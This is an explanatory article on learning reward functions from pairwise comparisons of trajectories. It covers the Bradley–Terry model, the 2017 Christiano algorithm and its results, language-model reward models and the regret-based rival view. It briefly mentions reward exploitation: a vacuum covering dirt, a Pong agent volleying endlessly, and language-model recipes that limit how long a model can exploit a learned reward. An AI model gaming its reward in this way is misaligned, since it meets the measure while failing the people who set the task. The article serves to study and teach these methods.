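# Learning a reward model from pairwise comparisons of trajectories

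## Background: learning a goal from comparisons of behaviour

Learning a reward model from pairwise comparisons is a way of teaching a computer program a goal that nobody has written down. A person watches two short stretches of the program's behaviour and says which is better. A learning algorithm uses hundreds or thousands of these answers to fit a reward model, a function that gives behaviour a numerical score, and the program is then trained until its behaviour scores highly. The method developed in robotics and games, and developers of language models later adopted it. Its early name was preference-based reinforcement learning. The name reinforcement learning from human feedback came later and is now more common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a wider field that also includes numerical ratings, corrections and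 comments in ordinary language.

### A robot that learns to walk

Suppose a simulated robot with a torso and two legs has to learn to walk. Its state at each moment consists of the angles and speeds of its joints and the height and tilt of its body. The robot takes an action by applying turning forces at its joints, and the simulator then computes the next state. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The policy is usually partly random, giving each possible action a probability in each state. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions as the robot follows its policy from a starting position until time runs out. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the second and a half in which the robot takes a single stride.

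A reward function gives each step of behaviour a number. For walking, a designer might award the robot a point for every centimetre it moves forward and take away a hundred when it falls. The sum of these rewards over a whole trajectory is the return, and the sum over one segment only is the partial return. Designers often discount later rewards, so that a reward $r_t$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1:

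$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.995$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 61% as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run has no fixed end and favours policies that collect their rewards early.

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. The walking robot starts with a nearly random policy and falls over. The algorithm records what happened, estimates which actions led to more reward than usual from the states where the robot took them, and makes those actions more probable. Then the robot tries again. Training may take millions of steps. Throughout, the reward function is the algorithm's only description of the task, so if a long forward dive earns more points than walking, the robot will learn to dive.

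### Goals that people can recognise but not state

Much of the difficulty therefore lies in specifying the reward function. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four problems with hand-written rewards. First, an agent may collect the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt instead of removing it. Second, the reward often has to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, and these are hard to balance. Third, a designer may want to rule out an outcome entirely, but standard algorithms break down with an infinite penalty, so the designer has to pick a finite one. Fourth, when several aims compete, the designer has to weigh them against each other without knowing the right trade-off. The resulting numbers can be quite arbitrary.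 *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues) cites a study of medical treatment that set the reward for a patient's death at −60.

An alternative is to show the agent what to do. In imitation learning, the agent copies a person's demonstrations; in inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain them. Both methods need someone who can perform the task, which is often impossible when the agent's body is unlike a human one, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note for simulated robots with many joints in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. Swarm robotics is harder still. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) pointed out in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* that an expert can hardly act as one robot in a swarm, and usually does not know what the single robot should do, because the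 goal concerns the swarm. Even with good demonstrations, a learner that copies them struggles to do better than the demonstrator.

People can often still tell better behaviour from worse. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, bases its method on the idea that an expert who cannot produce a behaviour may still recognise it, or recognise that one attempt comes closer than another. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), used a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot as a test. It is unclear what formula would reward the backflip, and nobody can demonstrate it with that body, but anyone can pick the better of two attempts.

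The goal can then be described in a sentence or two to the rater, the person who answers the comparisons. For a two-legged walker, Christiano's team told raters to look at the joint where the three limbs meet and choose the clip in which it moves further to the right. If the clips were roughly tied, raters were to choose the one in which the joint was higher. A person can easily judge whether two clips are roughly tied, but a programmer would have to decide how many centimetres that means.

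### Why comparisons and not marks

Someone who can recognise good behaviour could also score it, and in principle scores seem to provide more information than comparisons. A score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison has only two possible outcomes. One can also rank the items from their scores, so the scores seem to contain every comparison. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information to it.

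Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the argument on people and found that it fails. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to see the same items in pairs and pick the larger. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. People who compared the areas of circles directly got 6% of the pairs wrong, against 18% for pairs derived from numerical estimates. The figures were 17% and 46% for distances between cities, and 13% and 17% for ages guessed from photographs. Two tasks had no true answer, so the researchers counted disagreements between people instead; for advertising taglines the rates were close, at 29% and 31%. Direct comparison did better and was faster on all seven tasks, though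 some of the time saved probably comes from pairing the items, which leaves fewer answers to give. The theorem is sound but does not apply here, because people evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting.

Even if comparisons are less noisy than marks, they don't always give better estimates, because each comparison carries less information. Shah and colleagues worked out the smallest average error that any estimator can guarantee when it recovers the quality of $d$ items from $n$ answers. For marks this error is $d\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise. For comparisons it shrinks in the same proportion, but with a different constant. Comparisons therefore give a smaller error than marks only when their noise is low enough to make up for the information they lack.

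More recent studies have also found comparisons more consistent than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both methods, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when the experts compared paintings and 0.697 when they rated them. Each expert made far more comparisons than ratings, but the gap persisted when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a smaller test, with eight participants, in which comparing was faster and more consistent than rating.

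The usual explanation is calibration. Different raters use the same scale differently, and a single rater's use of it drifts over time. Someone who gives the robot's first successful shuffle an 8 has little room left on the scale when it begins to run. Comparisons avoid this problem, but they give only an order and, with enough answers, relative distances, not an absolute level. Zhao and colleagues tied the order back to a five-point scale using the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on most closely.

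The evidence that comparing is easier than scoring is weaker for clips of behaviour than for paintings and circles. Christiano and colleagues write that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially with simulated robots, but they report no measurements of this. They fit a model to people's answers instead of having a person reward the agent directly because the agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to watch.

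### The Bradley–Terry model

A learning algorithm needs an assumption about how answers depend on quality. The assumption has to allow for error, because a person who sees the same pair twice may answer differently. Almost all work on the subject starts from the Bradley–Terry model. The items being compared can be wines, photographs or chess players, and need not involve robots or time.

The model gives each item $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ wins against $j$ at $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. It is more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, the score $s_i = \log \pi_i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\pi_i$ then gives

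$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

which is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, applied to the difference between the two scores. Chess ratings work in the same way. In the Elo system the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them, and apart from the unit the formula is identical: one point of score here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

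| Difference in score | Same difference in Elo points | Probability that the higher item wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 174 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 347 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 695 | 0.98 |

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Many authors also multiply the difference by a number $\beta$, the rationality parameter, which expresses how reliably a rater picks the higher-scoring item. At $\beta = 0$ the rater chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of picking the higher-scoring item approaches 1. Doubling $\beta$ and halving all the scores leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show whether a rater's choices are consistent because the rater is careful or because the items differ greatly in quality.

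Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable. This works only if the answers connect the items well enough. If one group of items has won every comparison against the rest, the best-fitting gap between the two groups is infinite.

The model also assumes that the odds of people preferring one option to another multiply along a chain of comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this idea to the statistician I. J. Good. If raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1, but their actual answers may not fit this pattern.

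### From handwriting to robots

The psychology behind such models goes back to 1927, when Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, asked how to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two specimens several times does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone assumed that the impression a specimen makes varies around a typical value, and he spaced the specimens on a scale so that this variation follows a normal curve. The distance between two specimens can then be calculated from how often each is preferred. In his simplest case, a specimen preferred 76% of the time lies one unit above the other, where the unit is the standard deviation of the impressions made by a single specimen.

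Replacing Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo described it for chess tournaments in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In practice the two curves usually give very similar fits, as Hamilton and colleagues note, so the choice rarely matters much. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce justified the model with a general axiom of choice, which implies that the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that each option has a strength and that people choose it with probability proportional to that strength. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

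Researchers began using comparisons in reinforcement learning around 2011. In Akrour and colleagues' system for swarm robots, the robot shows a new behaviour, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the algorithm updates its estimate of what the expert likes and searches for a better candidate. Their follow-up, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), chose each new demonstration by how useful the expert's verdict would be, and a couple of dozen rankings were then enough on two small test problems. Wilson and colleagues replaced whole runs with pairs of short clips that begin in the same state, arguing that these are easier to judge, although their experiments used a program as the expert. Fürnkranz and colleagues ranked the actions available in each state. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined clip comparisons with deep neural networks and extended the method to video games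 and robots with dozens of moving parts.

### What a preference is about

These early papers make different assumptions about what the expert's answer means. Akrour and colleagues grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into typical situations, gave each situation a weight, and valued a run by the average weight of its moments. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli assumed that the expert preferred whichever clip was closer to what an ideal policy would have done from the same starting point. Fürnkranz's group did not assume that behaviour has a numerical value, and allowed for pairs that no one can rank, such as two treatments that are each better by a different criterion.

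The difference matters when the two clips start from different situations. Suppose that in one clip the walking robot is already at full speed, makes a clumsy step, and still covers two metres. In the other it starts half fallen, catches itself with a well-placed foot, and covers half a metre. The raters in the 2017 experiments had instructions to choose the clip "in which better things happen", which favours the first. A coach might well choose the second. Chess annotators have long used separate symbols for the quality of a move and the quality of a position for this reason. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that the two are not interchangeable, because an excellent move may only save a player from immediate defeat. A rater who can only pick one clip has to combine both judgements in a single answer.

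Researchers disagree about what people are reporting when they prefer one clip of behaviour to another. The standard view is that the rewards of the preferred clip's steps add up to a larger sum. A rival view is that people judge decisions, and prefer the clip whose actions come closer to the best ones available at the time. Others think that people judge a clip as a whole, for instance by how it ends or how smoothly it runs, so its value need not be a sum over its steps. The most sceptical position is that no single score can explain the answers, since people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

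## The standard view: a comparison reports which sum of rewards is larger

The standard view treats a preference as a noisy report about which clip has the larger sum of rewards. It assumes that some reward function exists whose sums predict the rater's answers, so a learner can infer the function from those answers. The rater does not have to add up any rewards. Christiano and colleagues built their 2017 system on this idea, which remains the usual starting point in robotics.

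### Two assumptions

Additivity is the assumption that a segment is worth the sum of the rewards of its steps. If segment $A$ consists of $k$ pairs of states and actions, its worth is the partial return

$$R_A = r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + \dots + r(s_{k-1}, a_{k-1})$$

Each reward depends only on the state and action at its own step. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the steps or on anything that happened before the clip began. Christiano and colleagues also leave out discounting, which treats raters as indifferent to when something happens in the clip. They say a discounted sum would also have been reasonable.

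A sum of per-step rewards can express some preferences that seem to depend on the whole clip, because the reward for a step can be any function of the state. In one of the 2017 tasks, a robot arm had to keep its tip near a target. Raters had instructions to treat being near for a while and far for a while as worse than staying at an intermediate distance. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the target. An arm at distance 0 and then 2 earns 0 − 4 = −4, while an arm that stays at distance 1 for both steps earns −2, so the sums rank the clips as the instructions require. A sum cannot express a preference between clips that contain the same steps in different orders, unless the state records what came before.

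The second assumption, noisy rationality, connects the sums to the answers. The probability that the rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is the logistic function of the difference between their partial returns:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with partial returns as the scores. The scale of the rewards absorbs the rationality parameter, so the reward function is the only unknown. Economists know the formula as the binary logit model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes fitting it as maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model whose alternatives are trajectory segments.

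### The loss, with an example

The reward model $\hat r$ is usually a neural network that takes in one state and action and puts out one number. To fit it, the learner adjusts the network until the formula gives a high probability to the answers that raters actually gave. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \Big[\, \mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu) \log P(B \succ A) \,\Big]$$

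where $\mu$ is 1 if the rater preferred $A$, 0 if the rater preferred $B$, and ½ for a tie. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, this is logistic regression on differences in reward.

Suppose the reward model currently gives the three steps of clip A the rewards 1, 0 and 2, and the three steps of clip B the rewards 0, 1 and 0. The partial returns are 3 and 1. The difference of 2 gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$ that the rater prefers A. If the rater prefers A, the loss for this comparison is $-\log 0.88 = 0.13$. If the rater prefers B, the loss is 2.13, and the learner must change the rewards a good deal.

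When two clips' reward sums differ by 10, the plain formula puts the chance of picking the worse one at about 1 in 22,000. People press the wrong key more often than that, however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. In the example, the probability of preferring A becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84.

| Rater's answer | Loss, plain formula | Loss, with 10% random answers |
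|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Tie | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| B is better | 2.13 | 1.85 |

The change is small here but matters when the two sums of rewards are very different. Predicted probabilities can no longer fall below 0.05, so a single absurd answer adds at most about 3.0 to the loss. Under the plain formula, the loss from such an answer keeps growing with the difference, and a few mistakes could distort the whole reward model.

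### Which step earned the preference

A rater who prefers clip A does not say why. Perhaps the last step was excellent and the middle one was a stumble. The loss cannot tell, because it depends on the steps only through their sum. Its derivative with respect to the reward of a step in the preferred clip is the same for every step:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial\, \hat r_t} = -(1 - P(A \succ B))$$

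The derivative of the loss with respect to a step's reward is $-(1 - P)$ for every step in the preferred clip and $1 - P$ for every step in the other, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the rater preferred A and $1 - P = 1 - 0.88 = 0.12$. An update with a learning rate of 1 therefore changes the rewards of A from 1, 0, 2 to 1.12, 0.12, 2.12 and those of B from 0, 1, 0 to −0.12, 0.88, −0.12. The predicted probability rises from 0.88 to 0.94, and the stumble gains exactly as much reward as the excellent step. The update is larger when the rater's answer is more surprising. If the rater had preferred B, every reward would have moved by 0.88 in the opposite direction.

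The model can learn which step mattered only from other comparisons. If stumbles also appear in losing clips, training on those comparisons lowers their reward again, while the reward for a good stride that keeps appearing in winning clips continues to rise. If a stumble and a good stride always appear together, no number of comparisons will separate their effects on the outcome.

A comparison changes the predicted rewards of all the steps in a clip by exactly equal amounts only when the learner stores a separate number for every state and action. In a neural network, each step's output receives the same training signal, but the outputs share weights, so learning about a stumble in one clip also changes the predicted rewards for similar-looking stumbles in others. A few hundred comparisons can therefore cover millions of steps, but this helps only if steps the network represents similarly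 are about equally good.

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) regard this ambiguity as a core limitation of existing methods. The learner trains its model to rank whole segments, then uses it to judge single steps, where nobody has checked its accuracy. They find that the same model predicts much better when it scores whole segments. Their method gives every step in a segment the same weight, which grows with the segment's total score, and trains the policy to imitate segments in proportion to that weight. It did better than earlier methods on simulated robots, although it also scores steps by advantage instead of reward, which belongs to the view that people judge decisions.

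The problem also appears on real robots. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model to overall preferences between attempts at setting a table. In the run they show, the learned reward jumps near the end, at a moment when the robot has not completed any part of the task.

### The 2017 algorithm

The system of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes at once. The first runs the agent in its environment and improves its policy by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's output as the reward. The second takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a rater. The third refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far. No process waits for the others, so the agent always trains on the latest reward model and the rater sees what the agent has recently learned to do. Because a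 changing reward can destabilise a reinforcement learning algorithm, the team chose policy-gradient methods, which had worked with changing rewards in earlier research.

The clips last one to two seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps for the simulated robots, depending on the task, and 25 steps for Atari games. The rater can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie enters the loss with $\mu = ½$, which moves the two sums closer together. The system discards pairs marked "can't tell".

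The team found in early experiments that the basic method needed several refinements. They train an ensemble of reward models, usually three, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. The system rescales each model's output and averages the results. It also holds out about 37% of the comparisons for each model to test for overfitting, and penalises large weights in the network. It adjusts the penalty so that the loss on the held-out comparisons stays between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A ratio near 1 suggests that the penalty is too strong for the network to fit the data well, and a much higher ratio suggests that the network is memorising the training comparisons.

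Comparisons do not determine the zero point or the scale of the rewards, so the system shifts the rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed spread before the agent uses them.

The ensemble also helps choose which pairs of clips to show the rater. The system draws about ten times as many pairs as the rater will see and has each member of the ensemble predict the winner of each pair. It keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most, on the assumption that an answer is most useful where the members disagree. The researchers call this a crude approximation. Ideally, the system would estimate how much each answer would improve the result.

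They also took care that the agent could learn the goal only from the comparisons. Many simulated tasks end the run when the robot falls over, and the agent could learn from this that falling matters, so they made all runs equally long. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score. About a quarter of the comparisons for the robot tasks were collected at the start, using trajectories from an untrained policy. After that, comparisons were requested less often as training went on.

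### What it achieved

The first tests used tasks with a known reward function, which the agent never saw. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained directly on the true reward. The researchers also used a simulated rater that always picks the clip with the larger true sum of rewards. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. The researchers guess that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward a little later, which makes it easier to learn from.

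The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. With simulated answers, the agents matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider. They approached its performance more slowly on Seaquest and Q*bert, and never matched it on Breakout and Space Invaders, though they improved a lot. Human answers usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

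The method is meant to teach behaviour for which nobody has a reward function. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. A two-legged running robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, using about 1,300 comparisons. In these cases the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching.

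The comparisons were cheap to collect. Contractors needed three to five seconds for each one, so a task took between half an hour and five hours of human work. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would save little.

These experiments are better evidence for the algorithm than for the theory of preference behind it. The simulated rater is built to compare true sums of rewards, so tests with it show only that the method works if the standard view is correct. The human raters' instructions also encouraged them to compare sums, by telling them to judge only the events in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation or how many lives it had left. Each result with human raters comes from a single run.

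### What happened when parts were removed

Christiano and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The most important result came from collecting all the comparisons at the start and training the agent on the resulting fixed reward model. Performance was poor and the behaviour sometimes bizarre. On Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, so they repeated the same volley endlessly. Clips of a beginner contain many missed balls and few winning shots, and as the agent improves, it reaches situations that no rater has compared. With fresh comparisons, a rater would see the endless volley and prefer a clip in which the agent scores. A fixed reward model cannot be corrected this way, which bears on whether a learned reward holds up under optimisation.

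On the robot tasks, the researchers also replaced clips with single frames, and the reward model learned much less from the same number of answers. People took a while just to work out what was going on, so a frame took nearly as long to judge as a short clip and gave them less information. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. The team settled on the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length. Shorter clips leave the learner fewer steps to divide credit among, and a single frame in principle leaves only one, but a clip must be long enough for a person to judge.

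Choosing pairs by disagreement helped less than one might expect, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. A further test trained the reward model to predict the true sum of rewards for each clip instead of learning from comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than the true sums, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the rewards were in effect plus or minus one, neither method was consistently better.

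Later work dealt with other inefficiencies. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robot behaviour, describes how the 2017 system led to PEBBLE. PEBBLE stores the agent's past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes, so old experience remains useful. It also lets the agent explore without any reward at first, so that the first clips raters see are more varied. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reports on a benchmark that tests both systems with simulated raters who make mistakes, favour recent events or skip pairs. Both systems did well when the raters made no errors, but much worse when the answers became more random, even though the formula allows for noise.

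### Language models: one answer, one step

Developers of language models use the same loss for a different kind of object. A rater sees a prompt and two complete answers and picks the better one. The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, so an answer could count as a trajectory of several hundred steps. The usual set-up ignores this. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it treats the complete answer as a single action. The prompt is the starting state, the answer does not determine the next prompt, and the reward model gives one score to the whole response. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the formula becomes

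$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

The sum now has only one term, which makes the additivity assumption unnecessary. The reward model scores the answer as a whole, so it can reward a conclusion that follows from the opening or penalise a contradiction between two paragraphs. The remaining assumptions are noisy rationality and a single score for each answer. Comparing answers also avoids the difficulty that two clips of a robot may begin in quite different situations, because both answers always respond to the same prompt.

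The design of the network reflects this view. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard version, in which a language model produces an output after every token, but training uses only the output after the last one. The reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of the reward model, then has to divide credit among hundreds of token choices and improve them using one score. Implementations usually set the discount factor to 1, so that the reward counts equally for early and late tokens.

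The success of language models trained in this way is therefore good evidence that a model can learn a useful score from comparisons, but it provides almost no evidence on whether people judge a sequence of events by adding up its steps.

### How people use the learned reward in 2025 and 2026

Learning from comparisons was once the central method in language-model training and is now one stage among several. Lambert gives the example of InstructGPT, OpenAI's recipe from around the time of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI trained a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then used it to train the language model on 31,000 prompts. Recent recipes use much more reinforcement learning, but a large part of it rewards the model for results that can be checked, such as a correct answer to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests. Developers still need a learned reward for qualities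 that no program can check, such as tone and helpfulness.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, illustrates current practice. Training against a Bradley–Terry reward model comes last, after separate stages for reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools. The stated reason is that a learned reward is easy to exploit, and a late stage gives the model less time to exploit it. The developers used an existing open reward model instead of collecting their own comparisons. They chose this over training directly on stored pairs because a reward model can score the language model's current answers. This final stage raised the model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 83% to 89% for hard prompts, and from 39% to 53% for creative writing.

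The same report describes where the reward model failed. It could not reliably judge whether an answer met a complicated set of constraints, so the developers kept such prompts out of this stage. With one set of varied and difficult prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. The developers also subtracted a penalty for long answers. Because the reward model stayed fixed throughout, this method lacks the continuing supply of new comparisons that proved so important in the 2017 experiments. Many developers compensate with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which Lambert describes as the most common change to the objective.

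NVIDIA's recent recipes move further from the original model. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs of answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) instead uses a generative reward model, a language model that reads two answers and predicts how helpful each is and which is better. Its developers cite several studies in which such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a generative reward model compares every pair of answers to a prompt during training, and the system combines the results into rewards.

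Recent robotics work still uses much of the 2017 design. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) calls a network that scores single steps the standard architecture, and fits it to segments of 50 steps. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the same sum, formula and loss for simulated robot arms, but change how the agent gathers behaviour to compare. Their agent plans towards situations where the predicted reward is high or its models are uncertain, and it needed fewer interactions on average than earlier methods. The original algorithm is also available in the open-source library imitation. Its documentation page, *Preference Comparisons*, describes an implementation that uses clips of 100 steps by default, offers an optional ensemble and so far supports only simulated raters.

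Not every project that uses the formula has people judge the pairs. *No Free Checker* observes that the pairwise format has stayed the same while the judging has moved from people to learned or simulated substitutes. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), for example, a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, compares scenes of a simulated robot arm at work. *MAPL* (2026) trains walking robots and allows either people or AI models to label the pairs. People still judge in some projects, such as *CHOP* (2026), where they compare the path a robot took with alternatives it could have taken.

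The largest of these efforts needs no new human answers. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a general reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Previous reward models of this type learned from successful demonstrations, where one can assume that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1. One can't assume this of a failed attempt, but the failure is still clearly worse than a success. The researchers therefore built comparisons automatically. They paired successes with failures, paired a video of the requested task with a video of a different one, and played parts of successful videos backwards so that the robot seemed to undo its work. Robots trained with the resulting rewards succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative in each kind of application. However, Robometer predicts the better video directly from the two videos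 together, rather than from sums of rewards. A separate output estimates progress frame by frame, and this estimate supplies the reward.

Experiments by Torne and colleagues give some idea of how useful a single overall preference is today. In a simulated task where a robot had to put two objects in the right containers in the right order, policies trained on overall preferences succeeded 73% to 79% of the time, compared with 17% for a method that learned from success and speed and 4% for plain imitation. In a second simulated task, training on overall preferences did not clearly outperform imitation. On four tasks with a real robot arm, raters struggled to give an overall preference, for instance when one attempt at serving toast was unhygienic and the other dropped the toast. Asking for separate preferences on speed, care and other qualities raised performance by 38 percentage points over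 the next best method.

### The case for keeping it

The best argument for additivity is that reinforcement learning already depends on it, because the agent maximises a sum of rewards. If the worth of a clip is a sum of the same rewards, then comparisons of clips lasting a second and a half can also be used to rank runs of several minutes that nobody has watched. On the standard view, the values of successive clips add up, whereas someone who thinks that people judge a clip as a whole has to explain how those values combine.

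The loss is also easy to work with. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A deep network loses this guarantee, but the gradient remains simple, and the gradient from one comparison with respect to the reward of any step is never larger than 1 in magnitude. The loss for each comparison involves only two clips, whereas a leading method for learning rewards from demonstrations has to compare each demonstration with every trajectory the agent could have produced. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the sum over all these trajectories can be computed directly only in small problems and has to be approximated in others.

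The learned reward model is an ordinary reward function, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. The 2017 team used one algorithm for robots and another for games, mostly with standard settings, and later researchers have used others. Torne and colleagues point out that some of the most popular algorithms need too many trials for physical robots, which narrows the choice there. The same limit applies when the reward is written by hand.

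A defender also does not need the two assumptions to be literally true. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading the Bradley–Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". On this reading, the fitted reward only has to produce good behaviour, and raters can correct its errors as long as they keep comparing trajectories while the agent learns.

The 2017 results on Enduro test this defence. The game gives points for passing cars, and an agent that explores at random rarely passes one. Human raters preferred clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing, even though progress alone earns nothing. The agent trained on their answers beat one trained on the game's score. For a defender, this shows that a fitted reward can be more useful than the official one. But the raters seem to have chosen the clip with the better driving, and they clearly weren't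 reporting which clip had earned more points.

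## The view that people judge the quality of decisions

On a rival view, people usually prefer the trajectory in which the agent made better decisions, given the situation it was in. The Enduro raters may have been doing this. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) formalizes this view, starting from two cases in which sums of rewards are misleading.

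In the first case, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid and loses a point with every step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away. The agent loses 2 points in both clips, so the standard formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them, which seems very unlikely. In the second case, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, so there is no penalty yet. In the other clip, a car that was about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape and loses some reward. The first clip has the higher total reward, so the formula predicts that raters will tend to prefer it.

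Such conflicts arise wherever the important rewards come late. In chess, go or football, the only reward comes with the final result, so all clips of equal length from the middle of a game have the same partial return.

### Segment regret

The regret view needs a measure of how good a situation is. The value of a state, written $V^*(s)$, is the return that an optimal policy can expect from that state onwards. If moves have no element of chance, the regret of a step is the value before it, minus the reward it earned, minus the value after it. When these are added up over a segment of $k$ steps, the values in between cancel:

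$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - (r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}) - V^*(s_k)$$

Suppose both clips on the grid begin five steps from the goal, in a state with value −5. After two steps towards the goal, the value is −3, so the regret is −5 + 2 + 3 = 0. After two steps away, the value is −7, so the regret is −5 + 2 + 7 = 4. Each wrong step adds 2 to the regret, one for the step itself and one for the step back.

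To apply the same calculation to the cars, suppose a car loses 100 points for a crash and 5 for a scrape. The first car starts in a safe position worth 0, loses nothing during the clip and ends in a position worth −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts in a position worth −5, because a scrape is the best possible outcome from there. It loses those 5 points during the clip and ends in a safe position worth 0, so its regret is 0.

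Knox and colleagues keep the logistic function and put regret in place of the sums:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)}}$$

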